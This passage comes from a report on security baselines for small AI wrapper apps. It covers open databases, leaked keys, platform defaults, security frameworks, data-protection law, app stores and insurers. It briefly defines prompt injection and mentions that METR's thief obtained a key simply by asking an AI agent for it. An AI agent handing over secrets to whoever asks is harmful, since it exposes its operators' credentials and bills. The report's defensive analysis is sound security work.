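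Google has been stricter about access to its models. Firerun's *Firebase Blocks AI Logic Apps Without App Check on Nov. 2* (2026) reports that Firebase would start rejecting Gemini requests from unverified apps in every project that used its AI service. Developers could postpone this to no later than 21 January 2027. Old versions of an app that lack the check stop working, which helps to explain why platforms give long notice before they tighten a default. The change protects developers from charges for unauthorised requests, but it would not have protected the users whose messages were in Chat & Ask AI's database.

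According to Chroma's changelog, version 1.0.0, from March 2025, no longer includes built-in authentication. An owner who follows Tonglet's advice and switches to the Rust server therefore has to put a separate login or a private network in front of the database. Orca's claim that every major vector database supports authentication no longer quite holds for Chroma.

Chroma has one safe default. When a developer starts it from the command line, it accepts connections only from the same machine, according to the Chroma Cookbook. But Chroma's *AWS*, a guide to running the database on Amazon's cloud, has readers connect to the server's IP address and includes no step for adding a login or restricting who may connect. Its red warning boxes cover memory, Amazon's bill and data loss. Another version of the guide did warn that anyone who knew the address could add and query data.

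Lovable added a security scan in 2025. The researcher who had reported the flaws in its apps objected that the scan checked whether row rules existed but didn't test whether they worked. The *Handelsblatt* survey covered projects from after the scan's introduction and still found about 4,000 apps that seemed to leak sensitive data. Lovable apps built on Supabase should now benefit from Supabase's new default, which may help more than the scan.

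### What OWASP, ETSI and NIST add

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security guidance, lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The nine controls overlap with the 2025 edition's entries on disclosure of sensitive information, weaknesses in vector databases and unlimited consumption of paid models. The list's first entry is prompt injection, which is text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions. Prompt injection played almost no part in the 21 cases, although METR's thief got the key by asking an agent for it.

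Open databases are an ordinary software problem, so OWASP's older list for web applications suits them better than its list for LLM applications. The older list puts broken access control first. A team building a wrapper should start with access control and turn to prompt injection once its app can send emails, run code or read documents from strangers.

ETSI, a European standards body, sets out 13 principles in EN 304 223, covering an AI system from design to disposal. Three of its additions are worth a small team's time: an asset inventory, an incident plan and disposal. For the wellness app, the inventory could be a page listing the eight places where the doctor's letter ends up. Disposal matters because a forgotten prototype with a key in its code cost one owner about $6,000. A team that trains no models can skip most of the standard's provisions on training data and model development.

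NIST, the US standards agency, released a draft Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. It applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to AI in three areas: protecting AI systems, using AI for defense and resisting attacks that use AI. A team of three can skip using AI for defense. The nine controls are nearly all preventive, and the framework mainly adds the work that follows a break-in, so the team should also decide in advance who revokes the keys, who keeps the logs and who tells the users.

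Most of the cases involved errors in a specific product's settings, but none of the three documents mentions such settings. The documents are more useful for finding gaps than as instructions.

### Checklists and false reassurance

Critics of checklists point out that a team can complete every item and still leave its app exposed. Linkable, for example, was exposed even though it had row-level security on, and some iPhone apps issued session tokens that still worked months later.

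Each control is best written as a test with a visible result. "A new account can't read or change anyone else's chats" is more useful than "Row-level security is on" because it describes what the user needs, and a developer can try it in ten minutes. Linkable's rules and those session tokens would have failed such tests. The tests are also easier to repeat after every release, which matters because METR's login and Google's map keys both changed after launch.

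False reassurance is harder to deal with, because the tool itself may be wrong. HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026) points out that all of Chroma's official examples used its faulty permission check, so a careful developer who followed the documentation would have believed that the check kept customers' data separate. Scanners can also give false reassurance. Abbi Labs, which sells a scanner, says outside scanners can safely test only whether strangers can read data, and miss rules that let them write it.

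A small team can't find every such flaw, but it can keep each customer's documents in a separate database if they are sensitive enough, and avoid telling users that the app is "secure" just because it passed a scan. A developer who trusts a clean scan and stops looking may end up worse off than one who never ran it. That could well happen to some teams, but most of the developers in these cases don't seem to have run any check.

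## Who could make small AI companies adopt a baseline?

Most developers in the documented cases could have found their own mistake in an afternoon, but only some fixed it after being warned by email. Getting the rest to act takes someone with power over them. Regulators can fine a developer, app stores can refuse an update, model providers can revoke an API key, backend hosts can change their default settings, and business customers can buy elsewhere.

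### Data protection law in Europe and Asia

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already requires every organization that handles personal data, however small, to protect it in proportion to the risk. A company that learns of a breach has 72 hours to tell its regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must tell the affected people too. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher.

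If a stranger opened the wellness app's storage bucket and read the doctor's letter, the developer would almost certainly have to report the breach, because health data is sensitive. The law also covers developers outside the EU who offer their app to people there, but fines are hard to collect from them. Clearview AI, an American face-search company, has left fines from several European regulators unpaid for years.

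No regulator seems to have announced a penalty over Chat & Ask AI, Vyro AI, 302.ai or the two companion apps. Investigations are often confidential and can take years, so some may be under way. Codeway, which makes Chat & Ask AI, is Turkish, and Turkey's regulator can investigate without a complaint. Mondaq's *Turkish Data Protection Authority launches ex officio investigation into Grok AI* describes such an investigation into the companies behind the chatbot Grok, opened partly because the regulator suspected that technical safeguards were missing.

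Regulators who look at chatbots have mostly asked about duties other than security. In November 2026 the Belgian authority reprimanded the company behind an app used to create personalized chatbots, because it had trained its models on users' sensitive messages without their explicit consent. According to Autorité de protection des données' *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, if the company doesn't comply within four months, it will owe €1,000 a day for each of two violations. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the largest technology companies, published *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) on its AI work from 2021 to 2025. The report groups its observations on AI under six headings, including transparency, children and legal basis, but none is security. The regulator's latest talks about AI agents, announced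 on 4 December, are with "global technology companies".

Singapore has published the closest thing to a ruling on AI-written code. *Bee Cheng Hiang customers' e-mail addresses exposed* (Chee, 2026) reports that Bee Cheng Hiang, a food company, exposed more than 95,000 customers' email addresses while sending marketing mail in batches of 1,000. *Singapore's First AI Data Breach Exposes 95,000 Emails* (Jungco, 2026) attributes the leak to AI-generated code that the company hadn't tested adequately. The company isn't an AI developer, but any user of a coding tool could make the same mistake.

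Regulators also learn from breach reports which safeguards fail. Danish organizations reported so many cases of staff pasting personal data into public AI tools that the regulator, Datatilsynet, changed its approach. Its *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) concludes that internal guidelines alone are often not enough, and asks for technical measures and checks that they work. It isn't about small app developers, but its finding fits the poor results of advice to developers.

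The best-known estimate of the effect of a notification duty comes from the United States, where states introduced breach-notification laws at different times. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti estimated in 2011 that these laws cut identity theft resulting from breaches by about 6% on average. This modest effect could have come from companies securing their databases or from people watching their bank accounts more closely. There seems to be no comparable estimate of how the GDPR affected open databases.

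Some countries are increasing fines for data leaks. Since 11 September 2026, South Korea can fine a company up to 10% of its annual revenue for leaking the data of 10 million or more people through intent or gross negligence, according to Brown (2026) in *Weekly Intel*. Before the change, South Korea fined the online shop Coupang the equivalent of $466 million over a leak affecting 37.55 million people, or about $12 per person. Very few wrappers have 10 million users, so the new maximum will rarely apply to them.

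The EU, by contrast, is moving to loosen its breach-reporting rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package under which companies would report only high-risk breaches to regulators and have 96 hours to do so. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. According to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), they also want longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report, but by early November no duty had changed. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026) reports that talks with the European Parliament can start only when its members have agreed their own position.

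A leak of intimate chats would probably still count as high risk under the new rule, but a leak of email addresses often wouldn't. Regulators would then no longer see the small cases that reveal a common fault.

### The US Federal Trade Commission

The United States has no general federal law on the security of consumer apps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, treats poor security as an unfair practice, or as deception if the company had promised to keep data safe. Messieh (2024), in *“Reasonable” cybersecurity in forty-seven cases*, counts 47 such cases over about two decades, up to mid-2024. That is roughly two a year across the whole economy, while the Lovable survey alone flagged thousands of apps.

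FTC cases do lead to specific requirements. A hacker reached the data of 10.1 million students in cloud databases run by Illuminate Education, a Wisconsin company. The FTC alleged that Illuminate had claimed to protect the data without taking reasonable measures to do so. The final order requires a security program, limits on collecting and keeping data, and deletion of data the company doesn't need. Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Consent Order with Illuminate Education* reports that the order lasts ten years, requires independent assessments and includes no financial penalty. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first offense of this kind, only for breaking an order later. It proposed the Illuminate order in December 2025, about four years after the hack.

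The sums can be larger when consumers have lost money. *FTC Settlement Requires Tech Company to Return Millions Stolen by Hackers* (Tilley) describes a company that ran a platform for moving digital assets and agreed to return what it had recovered after hackers took about $186 million.

An exposed chat history rarely causes a loss that anyone can prove. Zweifel-Keegan recalls in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, argued in a 2024 dissent that a finding of unfairness needs proof of substantial injury that consumers couldn't avoid. That dissent concerned a tool for writing fake reviews, and the statute also covers practices that are *likely* to cause injury, so a case over open chats is possible. A case based on a broken promise would be easier, and many wrappers promise in their privacy policies to keep chats secure.

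According to Law360's *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*, the agency has also rescinded a policy that required health apps to warn users when their medical data leaked. That requirement would have suited the wellness app. State notification laws remain, but many apply only to particular kinds of data, such as a name together with an identity number.

The FTC's current AI investigation focuses on the industry's leading companies. SecurityWeek's *FTC is Investigating OpenAI and Anthropic Over Possible risks to Consumers* (2026) reports that it includes other AI companies, but does not suggest that any are small. The FTC sent the first known subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, seeking information about recent safety and security incidents, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy* (2026).

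### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates the product itself. From 11 December 2027, software sold in the EU must come with secure default settings and protection against unauthorized access, and its maker must fix flaws for a stated period. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide revenue.

Part of the Cyber Resilience Act already applies. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, since 11 September 2026 makers have had to report any flaw that attackers are actively exploiting and any severe security incident. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for an exploited flaw, or within a month for an incident.

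The European Commission published guidance on the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act in July 2026. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance* explains that an app installed on a phone is in scope, while a browser-only app is not, unless it supports the functions of a product that is in scope. Two wrappers could share the same faulty database, and the law would cover only the one with a phone app. Most sites made with Lovable would fall outside its scope.

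The developer's server can count as part of the product. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* lists three conditions, and all three must hold:

- The processing happens at a distance.
- Without it, the product couldn't perform one of its functions, even a minor one.
- The maker designed and developed the software, or somebody did so under the maker's responsibility.

The wellness app's own server meets all three, since the app can't answer questions without it. Supabase's database software fails the third, because Supabase wrote it. The access rules are harder to classify, because the developer wrote them for a database that somebody else designed. They caused much of the trouble in these cases.

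The reporting duty also misses most of them. It applies once the maker learns that someone is exploiting a flaw, and in the five large log and bucket cases the companies learned only that a researcher had gained access. Some of these cases might still qualify as severe incidents. Three months after the duty took effect, there is no public measure of what it has changed.

### App stores

Apple and Google review each app before listing it in their stores. Apple's guidelines require "appropriate security measures" for user data, and since late 2025 they have required apps to get permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Reviewers mainly run the app and check its behavior and disclosures, so an app can pass review with every user's chats open to strangers. Chat & Ask AI was among the most popular AI apps in both stores.

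App store privacy labels don't help much, since developers fill them in themselves. In 2023, Mozilla compared the labels of 40 popular Android apps with their privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%.

An app store can scan apps for flaws and set deadlines for fixing them, as Google does. Its App Security Improvement program checks Android apps for known flaws, including some kinds of leaked cloud key, and warns the developers. For more serious flaws, it blocks updates after a set date until the developer fixes the problem. Google reported in 2019 that the program had led more than 300,000 developers to fix over a million apps. This is Google's own count, and some of those developers would have fixed the flaw anyway. But it is far larger than any other count of repairs in this field, and the apps were already on sale.

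The program inspects the app file, so it doesn't detect an open database. A store could add a check for open databases, since it can make developers agree to testing as a condition of sale. Harry checked 200 iPhone apps on his own, which suggests cost wouldn't be the obstacle.

Removing an app achieves less, and is more useful as a threat than as a remedy, because it doesn't close the database behind the app or take the app off anybody's phone. Tea, a dating-safety app with no particular connection to AI, left thousands of women's selfies and identity photos in an open storage bucket in July 2025, and strangers spread them online. Apple removed the app that October, citing its rules on privacy and moderation. By then the photos were already out, and Android users could still download the app.

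### Model providers

A provider can cancel a key in seconds and has good tools for finding some leaked keys. GitHub searches public code for strings that look like known types of key and alerts the companies that issued them. OpenAI and Anthropic take part, and Anthropic disables keys found this way. Since 2024 GitHub has also tried to block such strings before they reach a public project.

The effect of automatic revocation is hard to isolate. It may explain why so few of the old keys that Fishbein found on VirusTotal still worked. But GitGuardian reported in 2025 that about 70% of the working secrets it had found in 2022 were still valid. That figure covers keys for every kind of service, many of which have no automatic revocation.

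Scanning public code doesn't find keys inside phone apps, such as the 54 that Gao and colleagues collected. But a provider can see where requests come from. If thousands of home and mobile connections use a key at once, it is probably inside an app, and the provider could warn the key's owner without decompiling anything. OpenAI's and Anthropic's programming libraries already make it slightly harder to expose a key, because they won't run in a web page unless the developer turns on an option whose name begins with "dangerously".

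Providers can also set a low default spending limit for every new customer. Their incentives are mixed, because they may be able to charge for stolen usage. A low limit also stops a legitimate app when it suddenly becomes popular.

The large providers' terms restrict resale of access, but they don't stop resellers who use stolen keys. Governments can act against some of these resellers. The cases that China's internet regulator published in September 2026 include one about a service that relays access to large models (HexCode, 2026, *Key Takeaways from the CAC’s Latest Enforcement Cases*).

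None of these measures protects chat histories. When a wrapper leaks data, its model provider loses almost nothing, and no major provider is known to inspect its customers' databases.

### Hosted backends and coding tools

A change to the defaults at Supabase or Lovable reaches every new project, including those of developers who have never heard of access rules. No regulator or app store has that reach. But the company that sets a default faces few of the consequences when it fails. Users lose their privacy, the app's developer answers to them and to regulators, and the platform can say that it gave the developer instructions in its documentation.

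A strict default produces error messages and support requests, and it leads some beginners to give up. They may then go to a competitor whose tool works the first time, so the safest choice for users can be bad for a platform's business unless its rivals make it too.

Lovable and Supabase have tightened their security anyway. Bad publicity probably helped, since press coverage of a leak tends to name the platform along with the app. Publicity is less dependable than a legal duty because it works only on companies that journalists have heard of.

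The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will soon add some pressure. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for certain harm from defective software without proving negligence. Covered harm includes destroyed or corrupted data and medically recognized psychological injury, but not the loss of privacy itself. It is unclear whether a court would consider a database with loose access rules a defective product, or whose product it would be.

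### Business customers and insurers

A company that sells an AI wrapper to other businesses will usually have to answer a security questionnaire, and larger customers often ask for a SOC 2 report. In a SOC 2 audit, an accounting firm examines whether a company has the controls it describes. The stricter type also tests whether those controls worked over several months. The company chooses much of the scope, so a buyer has to check which systems the audit covered. An audit commonly costs tens of thousands of dollars, which is a lot for a three-person company. There seems to be no good study of whether audited companies leak less.

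The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is cheaper, at a few hundred pounds for the smallest firms, and more specific. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, user access and malware protection. The evidence for it looks impressive:

- The British government cites a figure of 92% fewer insurance claims among organizations with the controls in place.
- St James's Place, a wealth manager, required certification from the more than 2,000 small advisory businesses that work with it, and reported an 80% drop in security incidents.

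The first figure compares organizations that chose to certify with others, and careful organizations would have fewer claims anyway. The second is better because the firms had no choice, but we don't know what would have happened to incidents without the rule. Both figures mainly concern office computers and accounts. The scheme has excluded custom-built parts of web applications, so a wrapper could hold a certificate while its access rules let strangers read every chat. Only about 3% of British businesses reported having the certificate in the government's 2025 survey.

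Insurers have better data than anyone else because they can compare a company's security practices with its later insurance claims. In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' questionnaires with their claims. Hardening, which means closing unneeded services and tightening settings, was associated with a roughly 5.6 times lower likelihood of an incident, the strongest association of any control in the study. Some insurers also scan applicants' systems from the internet before issuing a policy, which would catch an open log database.

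Business customers and insurers have little influence over consumer apps, which have no purchasing departments to satisfy and may never buy cyber insurance. The users of Chattee and GiMe, for example, were in no position to send a security questionnaire.

### Should small firms have to meet a minimum?

People who want lighter duties for small firms can point to evidence that privacy law reduces the number of apps. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied 4.1 million apps on Google Play and estimated in 2022 that the GDPR caused about a third of them to leave the store. Entry of new apps fell by half. A legal duty requires a fixed amount of work, which a large company spreads over thousands of staff and a founder does in the evenings. If the result is fewer small apps, users are left with a few big suppliers.

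The Commission makes a similar case for the Digital Omnibus, which it expects to save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Some businesses want it to go further. In *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, the Swedish employers' federation Svenskt Näringsliv complains that the member states have taken a step in the wrong direction by retreating from simpler GDPR rules.

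Supporters of a mandatory minimum answer that a leak does as much harm whether three people or three thousand wrote the app. An exemption by headcount would cover many of the companies with the worst exposures. Users can't see how an app stores their chats, so careful developers get no reward for extra work that delays their launch. A minimum that binds everyone removes the advantage of skipping that work. Berjon's *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* argues more broadly that competitiveness depends on dependable rules, because people and companies do business where they can rely on the protections.

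Part of the disagreement goes away once the work of the controls is counted separately from the paperwork. The nine controls in the previous section would take about ten working days at most. That is a one-time use of 1.5% of the roughly 660 days a team of three works in a year. It's hard to argue that this is too much work for an app that holds people's medical letters. Risk assessments, records, audits and notifications to several authorities recur every year and do little to close an exposed database. The app study measured the effects of the GDPR as a whole, most of which has nothing to do with security, so it is evidence against the full set of requirements and not against a short list of controls.

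Since April 2024, Britain has required makers of consumer connected devices, whatever their size, to avoid easily guessed default passwords, publish a contact for security reports, and say how long they will supply updates. A similarly short list for apps might require that strangers cannot read a user's records, that users can report flaws, and that the company tells users about leaks. A regulator could test the first requirement from outside the company in a few minutes.

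The CRA is somewhat lighter on small firms. Its guidance pays particular attention to very small firms, according to CADE Project's *European Commission publishes guidance to support implementation of the Cyber Resilience Act*. Small firms face no fine for missing the 24-hour warning deadline, but they still have to meet the security requirements.

The stronger objection to a mandatory minimum is that nobody would enforce it. The FTC brings two cases a year, so a developer who ignored the rule would almost certainly face no action. A minimum would therefore be much more effective if a store or platform automatically checked for compliance.

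### Reach, cost and speed

| Who acts | What they can reach | Cost to a small developer | Time to take effect | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection regulators and the FTC | Nearly any app in principle, a few in practice | Low, until there is a case | Years | About 6% less identity theft from breaches after US notification laws |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Phone apps and the servers their makers wrote | Security work plus paperwork | Mostly from December 2027 | None yet |
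| App stores | Phone apps, including old ones that still need updates | A fix before the next update | Months | Over a million Android apps fixed, by Google's count |
| Model providers | Keys and bills, not chats | Almost none | Minutes to days | Unclear |
| Hosted backends and coding tools | Every new project, and old ones if the platform is willing to break some | Some extra setup | Weeks to months | None counted yet |
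| Business customers and insurers | Firms that sell to other companies | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | One sale or renewal | Fewer incidents and claims, in weak comparisons |

Hosted backends are the fastest and cheapest way to get new apps to adopt a baseline, and app stores have the best chance of reaching phone apps already on sale. An old website with an open database is harder to reach because the CRA doesn't cover it, it isn't in an app store, and Supabase's new default doesn't change its tables.

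The platform that hosts the database could still announce a date after which it will block public access to any table without row rules, unless the owner confirms that the data is meant to be public. A restaurant could keep its menu online with one click. Some abandoned apps would break, and their owners might not notice, but other people's messages should not be left in a database that nobody maintains.
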